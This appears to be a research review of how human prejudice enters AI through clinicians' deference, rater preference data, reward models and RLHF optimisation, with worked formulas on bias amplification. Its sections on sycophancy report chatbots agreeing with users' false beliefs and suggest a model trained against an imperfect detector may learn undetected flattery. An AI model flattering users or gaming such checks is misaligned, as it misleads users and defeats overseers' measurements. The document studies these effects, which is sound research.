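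Groh and colleagues suggest that the model prompted doctors to consider diseases they could not rule out, and that primary care physicians knew less about what to rule out on dark skin. This could widen the gap. Suppose the model correctly identifies a disease that the doctor missed in 40 of every 100 patients, whatever their skin tone. If the doctor recognises that the suggestion is right for 12 of the 40 patients with light skin but only eight of the 40 with dark skin, accuracy rises by 12 points for the first group and eight for the second, so the gap grows by four points even though the doctor does not want to treat anyone worse.

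Better training in how diseases appear on dark skin could help here, but it would do little about a doctor who dislikes a group of patients. Patients with dark skin also seem to have benefited from the AI, though less than patients with light skin. When Groh and colleagues counted any suggestion that doctors added to their lists, primary care physicians' accuracy rose from 17% to 47%, much more than the five-point increase in the gap between the two groups. Withholding the AI to keep the gap small would therefore have left both groups with worse diagnoses.

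### Studies that found no wider gap

Xu and colleagues also used a model they had balanced across skin tones, and asked members of the public to distinguish melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless moles. In this study, however, the gap in accuracy between skin tones narrowed, from 3.3 percentage points without AI to 1.7 points with it. The change is small enough that it could be due to chance.

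The tasks may explain why the two results differ. People who defer to a fair model tend to become about as fair as it is, and the members of the public in Xu's study deferred a great deal. The primary care physicians in Groh's experiment had to decide which of many possible diseases to take seriously, so their uneven knowledge had more influence on which advice they used.

Way, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Race- and Ethnicity-Stratified Analysis of an Artificial Intelligence–Based Tool*, found little change in the gap in accuracy between racial and ethnic groups of patients. Twenty primary care physicians and 20 nurse practitioners reviewed 1,047 real skin cases, some with AI and some without. The AI raised the physicians' agreement with a panel of dermatologists from 48% to 58%, and the nurse practitioners' from 46% to 58%. The gap between the patient groups with the highest and lowest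 agreement rose from 5.3 to 6.6 percentage points for physicians, and from 5.2 to 6.0 for nurse practitioners.

These increases are too small to suggest that the AI made care less equal. Agreement with dermatologists was highest on average for Black patients, both with and without AI. But a clinician could agree with a panel of dermatologists and share its mistakes, and in Groh's experiment, dermatologists' leading diagnoses were five points less accurate for dark skin.

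In *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2025) showed 50 US physicians a video of a patient with possible heart trouble. Either a white man or a Black woman played the patient, using the same script. The physicians answered four questions about risk and treatment, and could change each answer after consulting the language model GPT-4. They did not know the study was also about race and sex. The researchers had checked that GPT-4's suggestions stayed much the same whatever the patient's race or gender.

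| Patient | Correct answers before GPT-4 | Correct answers after GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| White man | 47% | 65% |
| Black woman | 63% | 80% |

Both groups of physicians improved by about 18 percentage points, so the trial found no sign that GPT-4 made their decisions more biased. But it left the existing gap between the groups almost unchanged, at 15 points compared with 16 at the start.

Physicians unexpectedly did better for the Black woman, whereas an earlier study with the same videos had found bias the other way. Goh and colleagues suggest that physicians may have been more careful because a researcher was watching, or that bias in medical decisions may not be consistent. With only 25 physicians for each patient and one medical case, the trial could also have missed a change of several points in the gap. The trial is useful evidence against a large increase in bias, but it can't show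 how GPT-4 would affect physicians who treat Black women worse.

Doctors in real clinics may also copy language models less than the experiments on wrong advice suggest. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which researchers could do little better than chance at telling from doctors' notes whether a chatbot had assisted with the consultation. They also found no significant differences in diagnoses, tests or treatment plans. The comparison covered patients as a whole, so it does not rule out changes that affected one group more than another.

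### Why deference is easier to study than prejudice

Researchers can study deference by inserting a wrong suggestion and counting how many doctors accept it. Studying whether AI amplifies prejudice is harder because they first need doctors who reliably treat one group worse, and they have struggled to find them in clinical experiments. Adam's participants showed no clear bias without AI, and the physicians in Goh's trial leaned in the opposite direction from those in the earlier study. Averages can also hide opposing prejudices among doctors, as they can among recruiters, so researchers would need to measure how differently each doctor treats the groups before giving all the doctors fair advice.

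*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) points out that most randomised studies of language models in diagnosis have used written cases or structured tasks instead of live consultations. A written case gives every doctor the same facts, but in a consultation a prejudiced doctor may ask a patient fewer questions or take their pain less seriously. An AI system that relies on what the doctor records would then base its advice on an incomplete account.

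## How do raters' prejudices get into training data?

A rater's prejudice enters the training data whenever it determines which of two answers the rater chooses, because the data record the choice but not the reason for it. Raters' beliefs clearly affect their labels, and changing the labels changes the finished model. Tracing a particular model's bias to its raters is much harder, because the developer's instructions, the selection of raters and the model's earlier training can all produce the same bias.

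### From a comparison to a changed model

Suppose someone asks a chatbot why their bread didn't rise, and raters choose between two answers. One begins "Your yeast is probably too old." The other begins "Your yeast probably too old" and is otherwise identical. Leaving out "is" follows the grammar of African American English, a dialect that outsiders often treat as bad English or mistake for rudeness. The two answers are equally helpful, so raters who cared only about helpfulness would choose each about half the time.

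Suppose 60 out of 100 raters choose the mainstream version. The developer stores each comparison as a question, a chosen answer and a rejected answer, so a rater who thinks the dialect sounds uneducated leaves the same record as one who thinks the company wants formal English.

The developer then trains a reward model, usually a language model adapted to give each answer a single score, r. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, sets out the usual formula for turning two scores into a predicted choice:

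chance that raters prefer A to B = e^(score of A) ÷ (e^(score of A) + e^(score of B))

Training adjusts the scores until the predictions match the raters' choices. To predict that raters will choose the mainstream answer 60% of the time, the reward model has to score it about 0.41 higher than the dialect answer. One question about bread would make little difference, but if raters choose this way across thousands of comparisons, the reward model can learn to give lower scores to the dialect itself, even in answers no rater has seen.

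Finally, the chatbot writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, give the rule that this training approximates:

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(β × score)

Here β sets how strongly training favors high-scoring answers. If β is 1, a chatbot that wrote the two versions equally often before training will write the mainstream one 60% of the time afterward. A larger β raises that percentage, which is one way training can magnify a bias.

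The effect also depends on how often the chatbot wrote the dialect version before the ratings. If it did so once in 100 answers, it would now do so about once in 150, so almost all of the gap would predate the ratings.

Some developers skip the reward model and train the chatbot directly on the comparisons, a method called direct preference optimisation. The raters' choices still determine which answers become more likely.

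### How raters' beliefs affect their labels

Raters' prejudices are easiest to study in labels for toxic language, because researchers can show all raters the same posts and ask about their beliefs. For an early study, *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues asked 641 Americans to rate how offensive and how racist 15 posts were. Five posts were anti-Black, five were harmless posts in African American English, and five contained swearing. Participants also answered questions about racist beliefs, such as denying that racial inequality exists.

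The more strongly participants held racist beliefs, the less racist they found the anti-Black posts (r = −0.57), a correlation that accounts for about a third of the variation between raters. Participants with stronger racist beliefs also rated the posts in African American English as more racist, but this correlation (r = 0.09) accounts for less than 1% of the variation. Black and white participants did not clearly differ in how offensive they found the dialect, so recruiting more Black raters would not necessarily change these labels.

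In a second study, 173 people rated 571 posts, and conservative raters found those in African American English more offensive and more racist. But some of these posts contained swearing or slurs, and conservatives in the first study were more offended by swearing even in posts that were not in the dialect. The evidence that prejudice affects labels is therefore weak for posts in the dialect, though it is strong for anti-Black posts.

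In *Whose Preferences?*, Lerner, Ash and colleagues (2024) showed 1,000 people pairs of comments, often toxic, that differed only in the group they mentioned, and asked whether it would be unfair to delete only one. People whose education ended with high school had about 21% lower odds than graduates of accepting unequal treatment. The researchers then trained classifiers on different groups' answers. These classifiers behaved differently, but a group's own classifier did not usually predict that group's answers best. Training on a group's labels may therefore fail to produce a system that reflects its views.

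Since 2025, researchers have traced raters' influence beyond labels and simple classifiers, into reward models and the systems developers train with them.

### Do reward models penalise a dialect?

In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on something close to the bread example. They took 1,843 questions from a standard benchmark, each with a better and a worse answer, and used software to rewrite them in African American English. On the rewritten versions, the models picked the better answer less often, by four percentage points on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of the 17 models.

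Some of the errors could matter for safety. When the question was "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?", one reward model correctly scored a refusal higher than an answer that gave a PIN. It reversed the ranking when the question became "What my partner iPhone PIN?"

All 17 reward models also scored the mainstream English version of an answer higher than the dialect version, with effect sizes between 0.44 and 1.03 standard deviations. But on 2,365 pairs of texts written by people, nine models scored the dialect higher, six scored mainstream English higher, and two showed no clear difference.

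Neither test is ideal. The human-written texts were mostly social media posts with no question attached, which is not what reward models normally score. The software's rewrites may have sounded awkward, so the reward models may have been penalising clumsy text. In an earlier check of one of the tools, students who spoke the dialect gave its output only three out of five for naturalness. There is good evidence that the reward models are less accurate on these rewrites, but it is still uncertain whether they generally score the dialect itself lower.

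When the question was in the dialect, the reward models still gave higher scores to answers in mainstream English. Training on these scores could teach a chatbot to avoid the dialect, though the dialect's speakers may not want a chatbot to imitate them. Mire and colleagues mention a study in which speakers found a chatbot that used the dialect less trustworthy than one that used standard English.

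### Four sources that look alike

A penalty for dialect could come from any of four sources, so even a clear one would not show that the raters were prejudiced. Telling the sources apart requires changing one while keeping the others the same.

| Source | How it could penalise the dialect | What an experiment would change |
|---|---|---|
| Raters' prejudice | Raters reject good answers because of how they sound | The raters' choices |
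| Selection of raters | Few raters know the dialect, so most find it harder to follow | Who does the rating |
| Developer's instructions | The guidelines ask for formal English | The guidelines |
| Pretraining, the model's initial training on vast amounts of text | The model saw mostly mainstream English before any rater was involved | The starting model |

In *From Preferences to Prejudice*, Cai, Qiu and colleagues (2025) took millions of pairs of pictures, one of a man and one of a woman doing the same activity. They trained one reward model as if raters had always preferred the man, and another as if raters had always preferred the woman. They then used each reward model to tune the same video generator and gave it prompts that did not mention gender. Men made up about 90% of the people in its videos before tuning, 98% after tuning with the model that favored men, and 65% after tuning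 with the model that favored women.

This is strong evidence that raters' choices alone can change a finished model, although real raters are never so one-sided. Cai and colleagues also studied reward models trained on real ratings. In one public dataset, HPDv2, raters preferred pictures of men for 18 out of 26 activities. The reward model trained on these ratings started from CLIP, which leaned very slightly towards women (−0.07, where zero is balanced), and ended up leaning strongly towards men (0.60). Tuning a video model with this reward model raised men's share of the videos to 96%.

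The ratings must have caused most of that reversal, because CLIP did not have the bias beforehand. But the ratings may not reflect prejudice. The pictures in real comparisons differed in many ways besides gender, and the pictures of men may have been better pictures.

Pretraining may explain more of the results for PickScore, another reward model that started from CLIP. Its raters preferred pictures of women for 11 of 18 activities, a majority that could easily be due to chance. Tuning with PickScore cut men's share of the videos to 69%, which Cai and colleagues attribute to the model's preference for women. But that preference (−0.12) was hardly larger than CLIP's, so the raters may have contributed little to it.

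For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate a chatbot's answers to questions involving gender. Men rated the answers about 18% less toxic than women did. The researchers then tuned seven language models separately on each group's ratings. Models tuned on women's ratings scored about 3.5 percentage points lower for toxicity than those tuned on men's.

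Models tuned on white raters' judgements also scored nearly five points higher for emotional awareness than those tuned on Black raters' judgements. However, another language model, GPT-4o-mini, gave these scores. Black participants had rated the original answers as more emotionally aware than white participants had, so they might have scored the tuned models differently from GPT-4o-mini. The experiment shows that the choice of raters affects a model's behaviour, but people can disagree about toxicity or emotional awareness without being prejudiced.

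There is less evidence about the effect of instructions, because none of these experiments gave the same raters two different sets of guidelines. In a short review, *Blind Spots and Biases*, Gautam and Srinath (2024) argue that badly designed instructions can prime raters for or against something. Even good instructions may not prevent bias. Sap and colleagues note that researchers building many older toxicity datasets gave raters detailed definitions, and some deliberately chose raters with liberal views. Some of these datasets were still biased against African American English.

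Christian and colleagues isolated the effect of pretraining by training different starting models on the same ratings. They then had the resulting reward models score one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever. Those based on Meta's Llama gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement and freedom, while those based on Google's Gemma favoured words about love and relationships. The gap narrowed as the researchers added ratings and had mostly closed by about 100,000 comparisons, but reward models based on a third model, Qwen, still differed from the others at that point.

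These are differences in values rather than prejudices against a group. Still, they show that two developers could use identical ratings and get models with different biases, and that a small set of ratings may do little to correct what a model learned in pretraining.

Other researchers have tried to infer the source without isolating it. In *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*, Kumar, He and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on legal advice from Reddit, treating comments with more upvotes as preferred. They then started each answer with a statement of identity. One reward model scored an answer higher with "I am a woman" than with "I am a man" about 90% of the time, and higher with "I am black" than with "I am white" 79% of the time.

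Kumar and colleagues found this kind of sensitivity with seven different starting models and take that as a sign that it came from the ratings. That is plausible, but the starting models had probably learned from much of the same internet text, so they could also have shared a bias from pretraining. Adding any one of the identity statements to an answer also raised the reward model's score at least 90% of the time, so the model may have been responding partly to personal statements in general.

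Identifying the source of a prejudice is even harder when testing finished reward models. *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026) reports widespread racial and gender differences in how reward models score images, especially for prompts about occupations. Elle compared seven reward models' scores with American opinion surveys and found that the scores came closest to the views of people in the South with less formal education. Ranking groups by how closely their views matched the scores also gave a fairly similar order for each model.

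A reward model that scores every option about the same will most resemble whichever group has the most evenly divided opinions, even if nobody from that group rated anything. The resemblance therefore doesn't show that these groups supplied the ratings.

### When disagreement is information

Raters often disagree. In Ali and colleagues' study, people who rated the same answer for the same quality gave different ratings about 85% of the time. Developers commonly resolve these disagreements by keeping only the majority's view.

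Suppose ten people rate a post containing a coded insult that only three of them recognise. A majority vote labels the post harmless, and the training data keeps no record that anyone objected. If the same three people are outvoted every time, the model never learns to recognise such insults. In the bread example, mainstream English would beat the dialect by 60% to 40% in every vote, so a reward model trained only on the winners would learn that people always prefer mainstream English.

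Ali and colleagues compared five ways of handling disagreement, using the same collection of toxicity ratings.

| Ratings used for training | Reduction in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Every rating | 0.242 |
| The average for each answer | 0.229 |
| The majority's rating | 0.158 |
| One rater's rating | 0.146 |
| Only unanimous ratings | 0.039 |

The unanimous ratings probably did badly because they covered so few answers. Keeping every rating also provided more data than a majority vote. But averaging reduced toxicity much more than a majority vote did, even though both give only one label per answer. This suggests that the minority's ratings contained useful information. Some answers may have had no majority, though, since each had only about three raters and the scale had five points.

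Keeping every rating also keeps the prejudiced ones. If three of ten raters call a harmless post toxic because they dislike its dialect, a majority vote keeps their prejudice out of the label. But the vote discards the less common view whether it is informed or bigoted.

Developers can better tell whether disagreement among raters follows a pattern or is mostly carelessness if they know who gave each rating and why. PRISM, a dataset from 2024, records details such as raters' religion, education and region. Ali and colleagues describe DICES, a dataset from 2023, as treating disagreement as a signal about safety. Developers still can't use these details to determine what a group thinks, because people within each group in Ali and colleagues' study also disagreed a great deal.

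Lerner and colleagues trained a separate classifier on each group's answers and gave the classifiers equal weight, so that a large group could not outvote a small one by supplying more labels. Together, the classifiers predicted the judgements of people who belonged to particular combinations of groups better than a single classifier trained on everyone's answers.

Even a well-chosen group of raters can only choose among the answers they see. For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), Zhang, Milli and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and found that their preferences varied much more than the answers of 21 language models. When a model wrote four answers to the same question in the usual way, only 15% of the sets included one that reflected traditional values. Asking the model for four answers with diverse values raised this to 60%. The researchers used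 this method to collect 233,319 new comparisons.

Mire and colleagues found little African American English in the datasets used to train reward models. When both answers in a comparison are in mainstream English, raters can neither reject the dialect out of prejudice nor choose it, so their ratings do little to correct what the model learned about the dialect in pretraining.

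## When does training on human feedback magnify a rater's bias?

Training on human feedback magnifies a rater's bias when answers that fit the bias earn higher rewards than the alternatives and the developer trains the model hard to earn those rewards. A slight preference among raters can then become a strong tendency in the model. Researchers have worked out the mathematics of this effect and tested parts of it on sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with users who are wrong. There is less evidence about prejudice against social groups, and some of it shows that training reduced the prejudice.

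### How a slight preference grows

Suppose teenage girls ask a chatbot for career advice, and 20% of its answers steer them away from engineering but are otherwise identical to the rest. Raters choose the answer that steers girls away in 55% of comparisons between one that does and one that doesn't.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse what training does with a preference like this. They start from the Bradley-Terry model, the formula in the last section that turns two scores into a predicted choice. Working backwards from the raters' choices gives the difference between the two scores:

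reward gap = ln(0.55 ÷ 0.45) ≈ 0.20

In the ideal case, training then follows the same rule as in the bread example. In full, it is:

new probability = old probability × e^(β × reward) ÷ Z

A larger β again means stronger optimisation. Dividing by Z, the average of e^(β × reward) over the original model's answers, makes the new probabilities add up to 1. At β = 5, the odds of steering are multiplied by e^(5 × 0.20), or about 2.7, and rise from 0.25 to 0.68. The share of answers that steer therefore rises from 20% to about 40%.

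| Optimisation | Share that steers, if raters prefer it 55% of the time | Share that steers, if raters are indifferent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 20% |
| β = 1 | 23% | 20% |
| β = 5 | 41% | 20% |
| β = 10 | 65% | 20% |
| Best of 16 | 97% | 20% |

If half of the original answers had steered, the share at β = 10 would have been 88%, far more lopsided than the raters' 55%.

The last row of the table shows a different method, best-of-N sampling. The developer leaves the chatbot as it is, generates N answers to each question and shows the user the one with the highest reward. With 16 answers, a girl avoids the biased advice only if none of the 16 contains it, which happens 0.8^16 of the time, or about 3%. The size of the raters' preference makes no difference. If they chose the biased answer only 51% of the time, and the reward model learned this exactly, she would still get the biased advice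 about 97% of the time.

Real answers differ in many other ways, which greatly reduces how much best-of-N magnifies the bias. Suppose quality varies enough that an answer one standard deviation above average beats an average one 73% of the time. The best of 16 is then usually selected for its quality, and only about 26% of the selected answers steer. The figures for β would stay the same if answers that steer are no better or worse than the others.

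### What decides the direction

Shapira and colleagues prove a general result for any trait an answer can have:

change in the trait's share = covariance of the trait and e^(β × reward) ÷ Z

The covariance is positive if answers with the trait tend to have above-average weights, where an answer's weight is e^(β × reward). When an answer either has the trait or lacks it, the result becomes easier to use:

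change in share = p × (1 − p) × (W₁ − W₀) ÷ Z

The original share is p, and W₁ and W₀ are the average weights of answers with and without the trait. In the career example at β = 5, W₁ is 2.73, W₀ is 1 and Z is 1.35, so the share rises by about 20 points. Because of the p × (1 − p) factor, training changes the share most when the original model's answers are split between having the trait and lacking it. The same rewards make little difference if nearly all or nearly none of the answers have it.

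When β is small, the weights are close to 1 + β × reward, and the change is approximately

β × p × (1 − p) × difference in average reward

So under weak optimisation, a trait spreads if answers that have it earn a higher reward on average.

Strong optimisation can have the opposite effect, because the exponential gives most of the weight to the few highest-scoring answers. Suppose every answer that steers now gets a reward of 1, while 95% of the others get 0 and 5% get 3. The answers that steer still have the higher average reward, 1 against 0.15, and at β = 1 their share rises from 20% to 26%. But at β = 2 their share falls to 8%, and at β = 3 to about 1%. If the few highest-scoring answers are biased, strong optimisation can instead spread a bias that weaker optimisation would have reduced.

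### Why more ratings don't remove the bias

Collecting more ratings reduces random error, but if the raters share a preference, it only measures that preference more precisely. The table shows the range in which the raters' observed preference would fall 95% of the time if their true preference were 55%. It also shows how training at β = 10 would change the 20% share in the career example.

| Comparisons | Observed preference for steering | Share that steers after training |
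|---|---|---|
| 100 | 45% to 65% | 4% to 99% |
| 10,000 | 54% to 56% | 56% to 73% |
| 1,000,000 | 54.9% to 55.1% | 64% to 66% |

Training on 100 comparisons could make the chatbot much better or much worse by luck, but training on a million will almost certainly make it worse.

This can happen even when only some raters are biased. If 10% of raters always choose the biased answer and the rest choose at random, the overall preference for it is again 55%. Taking a majority vote makes the bias worse. If three raters judge each comparison and the developer keeps the majority's choice, the biased answer wins 57% of the time instead of 55%, and its share after training at β = 10 is 84% instead of 65%.

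Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that even the effects of tiredness and stress may not average out across raters. Raters under the same strain might all start to prefer, say, more emotional answers, and checking whether they agree would not reveal the problem. They present this as a hypothesis and have no data on it yet.

### Do real rewards favour agreement?

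Shapira and colleagues apply their theorem to one trait, agreement with a user's false belief. In one example, a user asks whether muscle turns into fat without exercise and adds, "I think the answer is Yes". A sycophantic chatbot agrees.

Raters might prefer an answer that agrees with the user because it seems kinder, or because they share the user's belief. The second explanation is closer to prejudice, since the rater rewards an answer for matching their own opinion. If that explanation is right, models should become more sycophantic when people rate answers to their own questions than when they rate answers to a stranger's. Shapira and colleagues conjecture this but don't test it.

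They first tested how reward models score answers that agree with a mistaken user. They took factual questions, mostly from the TriviaQA and TruthfulQA datasets, and added a user's wrong guess or an objection to a correct answer. For each question, a language model wrote 64 answers under instructions to support the user and 64 under instructions to be accurate. Three public reward models, all trained on human comparisons, then scored the answers. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, the answers that agreed with the user scored higher on average. The largest reward model did no better than the smallest.

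The rewards favoured the truth on most questions, but on a large minority they would push a chatbot away from it. Style may explain some of these cases, because answers written to support someone probably also sound warmer and more confident, and the researchers did not control for this.

Next, they generated N answers to each question with a different model and chose the one the reward model scored highest. As N grew, the chosen answers became more sycophantic on the questions where agreement had scored higher and less sycophantic on the others. The selection method nearly guaranteed this. More usefully, the reward model's preference for or against agreement, measured on one model's answers, also predicted how sycophancy changed in another's.

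They also compared that second model with a version trained further by reinforcement learning, which was more sycophantic. This comparison is closer to how developers build chatbots, but it covers only one pair of models, and other parts of the training could have caused the change. None of the experiments measured the raters themselves, so the claim that biased raters lead to biased rewards relies on the mathematics.

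### How much sycophancy comes from raters?

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) analysed a dataset of human comparisons of AI answers from the AI company Anthropic. Whether an answer matched the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors of which one raters chose, although they also favoured truthful answers. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) found a weaker pattern across three datasets, including Anthropic's. The preferred answers were only somewhat more validating on average, and the largest differences were often in conversations where agreeing with the user was appropriate.

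Much of a model's sycophancy may also be there before any rater compares its answers. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) followed three open models through each stage of training, using three tests of sycophancy. Supervised fine-tuning, which usually follows pretraining, teaches a model to imitate example answers. By the end of that stage, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy they would have after training on preferences. Across the nine combinations of model and test, preference training raised sycophancy in four, by an average of 4.2 percentage points, lowered it in four, and left it unchanged in one.

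Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, found that the answer depends on the kind of sycophancy. Straight after pretraining, all the models they tested gave weight to a claim in the question, such as "I think the answer is B", but mostly kept their answer when a user simply objected to it. Every model with further training gave way to such objections more often. Yang and colleagues found that models often gave way straight after pretraining, but their simulated users gave justifications and citations, which is a harder test than a bare objection.

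Raters' preferences are therefore probably a secondary cause of sycophancy in these open models. The theorem predicts such mixed results if rewards favour agreement on some questions and correction on others. On one test, a model already agreed with users 92% of the time before preference training, so the training could not have raised that rate by much.

### Penalising agreement

Shapira and colleagues propose to subtract a penalty, λ, from the reward of any answer that endorses a user's false belief. The smallest penalty that stops training from increasing sycophancy is

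λ = ln(W₁ ÷ W₀) ÷ β

or zero if training would not have increased it anyway. In the career example, the same formula gives a penalty of 0.20 for steering, which exactly cancels the reward gap and keeps the share at 20%. They prove that this is the least disruptive correction. Of all the models no more sycophantic than the original, it gives the one closest to what ordinary training would have produced.

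Papadatos and Freedman (2024) had already tried a similar penalty in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, using a small classifier trained on the reward model's internal activity to detect sycophancy. They asked a chatbot for feedback on 300 poems, sometimes adding that the user really liked or disliked the poem. When they used the ordinary reward to select feedback, the selected feedback depended more on the user's opinion as the number of answers to choose from increased, up to 32. With the penalty, it depended less on the user's opinion.

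To apply the penalty, the developer has to know which questions contain a false belief and have a reliable way to detect agreement with it. People often imply their beliefs instead of stating them, and a model trained hard against an imperfect detector may learn to flatter users in ways the detector misses. Calculating a separate penalty for every question is impractical. A single penalty keeps average sycophancy from rising, but it will be too strict on some questions and too lenient on others. Neither study measured how much of the usual benefit of preference training remains when the penalty is applied.

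It also does nothing about the bias a model started with. In the career example, one girl in five would still get the biased advice. Prejudice can also be harder to detect than agreement, because it may not be visible in any one answer. A single story about a male engineer is unobjectionable, and the problem appears only across many stories, when nearly all the engineers are men.

### Does training magnify social prejudice?

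The theorem covers prejudice as well as sycophancy, because its algebra is the same for any trait. But it only describes what happens if prejudiced answers earn higher rewards, and the research on sycophancy can't show whether they do. A direct test would measure raters' prejudices, train the same model on their ratings at several strengths, and compare the results with those from training on unprejudiced people's ratings. Each existing study does part of this. For example, the video experiments in the last section showed that one-sided ratings can push a model further towards men, but the researchers invented those ratings.

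*Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) found that leading reward models favour text that goes against stereotypes about race and religion, but favour stereotypical text about gender and profession. Averaging across all four categories can give a score close to zero, which makes a biased model look neutral. If the models score ordinary conversations the same way, the theorem predicts that weak optimisation would reduce racial stereotypes and spread gender ones. Reward models that did better on a standard benchmark tended to avoid racial and religious stereotypes more, but not gender stereotypes.

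In *The Root Shapes the Fruit*, Ovalle, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2024) came closest to testing a finished model's prejudice. They had language models continue openings such as "Alex is genderfluid and", and used a classifier to count the negative continuations. The table shows how much more often, in percentage points, the continuations were negative for transgender, nonbinary and other gender-diverse people than for people described simply as men or women. The preference training used direct preference optimisation, at a setting equivalent to β = 10.

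| Model | Original gap | Preference training only | Fine-tuning only | Fine-tuning, then preference training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 2.8B | 14.7 | 10.9 | 14.6 | 14.7 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 11.3 | 8.0 | 12.5 | 15.5 |
| Llama 7B | 7.0 | 6.8 | 10.2 | 13.6 |
| Llama 13B | 3.9 | 9.5 | 12.3 | 13.1 |

The same comparisons can shrink or magnify a prejudice, depending on the starting model. On its own, preference training narrowed the gap in both Pythia models, barely changed it in the smaller Llama and more than doubled it in the larger one. When it followed fine-tuning, as it usually does, it widened the gap by about three points in two of the models and by less than one in the others.

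These results don't show that the raters were prejudiced. Some of the preference data came from Reddit and included arguments about transgender athletes, but Ovalle and colleagues did not separate the effect of the preferences from that of the models' existing biases. They also found that, in seven of the eight models with preference training, the training made stigmatising sentences about gender-diverse people more likely relative to the same sentences about men or women in 58% to 92% of pairs. But the sentences in each pair named different groups, so training may have made words such as "transgender" more likely in general.

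The clearest case of training reducing a prejudice comes from OpenAI's models. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2024) compared four of them before and after reinforcement learning, on 19 kinds of request such as writing a story or a performance review. The researchers gave each model the same requests from users with typically female and typically male names, and had GPT-4o judge whether differences in the answers reflected a harmful stereotype. These stereotypes became less common in every kind of request, falling to about a fifth of their earlier level overall. GPT-4o's judgements of gender stereotypes closely matched those of human raters (r = 0.86). Other safety measures may have contributed to the fall, and the study did not examine the ratings used in training, so we can't tell from it whether unprejudiced raters were the reason.

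Training could also reduce one form of a prejudice while magnifying another. Suppose 2% of a model's answers are openly bigoted and 18% are subtly biased. Raters prefer an openly bigoted answer to an unbiased one 1% of the time, but they prefer a subtly biased answer to an unbiased one 60% of the time. At β = 1, openly bigoted answers fall to 0.02% of the total and subtly biased ones rise to 25%. At β = 5, subtly biased answers reach 63%. Someone who tested only for open bigotry would miss this increase and conclude that the training had worked.

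In *Aligning to What?*, Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025) found a milder version of this split. They trained Llama 3 on Anthropic's comparisons with three different methods, then measured which personality traits it associated with Black and white people. When the test named a race, training could change the associations noticeably. When only a quotation in African American English or mainstream English implied race, the associations hardly changed with any method, so the hidden bias remained but did not grow. The theorem predicts this result if raters seldom had to choose between the dialects, because comparisons that never involve a trait create no reward gap for it.

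## Can a small bias grow as people and models learn from each other?

A small bias can grow when a model learns from people's slightly biased answers and other people then learn from the model. Researchers have shown this over a single round, mostly with quick judgements about faces and moving dots. Growth over many rounds would depend on how much the model exaggerates the bias and how much of it people pick up. Chat assistants that tend to agree with their users seem less harmful than most experts expected, although the experiments didn't have reviewers judge people from different groups.

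### One round of the loop

Glickman and Sharot studied this problem with 1,401 participants in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (2024). In their main experiment, 50 people each saw 100 arrays of 12 faces, each for half a second, and decided whether the faces were, on average, more sad or more happy. Half of the arrays were sadder, but participants answered "more sad" 53% of the time. The researchers then trained a neural network on these 5,000 answers. It classified 65% of 300 new arrays as more sad, although again only half of them were.

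Another 50 people then did the task, first alone and then with the network. Alone, they answered "more sad" 50% of the time. With the network, they gave an answer, saw the network's answer to the same array, and could change their own. The main measure was their first answer, which they could not have copied because they had not yet seen the network's. These first answers were "more sad" 56% of the time on average, rising from 51% in the first of six blocks to 61% in the last.

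People did not amplify one another's bias this way. When 50 people studied the first group's answers instead and then judged new arrays, they answered "more sad" 55% of the time, not clearly more often than the first group. Participants who saw these people's answers hardly changed.

Glickman and Sharot also misled two further groups about where the advice came from.

| Source of the advice | What participants believed | Changed their answer after a disagreement | Rise in "more sad" first answers |
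|---|---|---|---|
| Network | It came from an AI | 33% | 6.4 points |
| Network | It came from a person | 17% | 3.9 points |
| People | It came from an AI | 32% | 2.5 points |
| People | It came from a person | 11% | 0.9 points |

Participants were much more willing to change an answer when they thought an AI disagreed with them, whoever had really given the advice. But how much bias they learned depended more on the advice than on who they thought had given it. The network's answers leaned further towards "more sad" than people's did and were probably more consistent, which would make the pattern easier to learn.

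The bias grew along the chain, from three points in the first group to six in the last, and reached people who would probably have been fair without it, which differs from strengthening a prejudice that people already have. The participants who worked with the network leaned slightly at first (52%), but that lean disappeared with practice before they saw any advice.

### Why the network exaggerated the lean

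A network that has to choose one answer will match people's answers most often if it always chooses the more common one. Suppose 53 out of 100 people call a certain kind of array sad and 47 call it happy. A network that learns this will call every such array sad.

This should matter more when the training labels are noisy. Glickman and Sharot tested the idea by training the same network on three sets of labels, each with the same small bias.

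| Training labels | Accuracy of the labels | "More sad" among the labels | "More sad" among the network's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| True answers with 3% switched | 97% | 53% | 53% |
| Participants' answers | 63% | 53% | 65% |
| Random answers | 50% | 53% | 100% |

With accurate labels, the faces predicted the label almost perfectly, so favoring "more sad" didn't improve the network's accuracy, and a bias of three points stayed at three. With participants' noisy labels, the bias grew to 15 points. With random labels, the faces were useless for predicting the label, and the network did best by always answering "more sad", which was right 53% of the time.

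Researchers had already seen this kind of exaggeration in image classifiers. In *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification*, Leino, Black and colleagues (2018) describe pictures in which the cook was twice as likely to be a woman as a man. A model trained on them was five times as likely to identify the cook as a woman.

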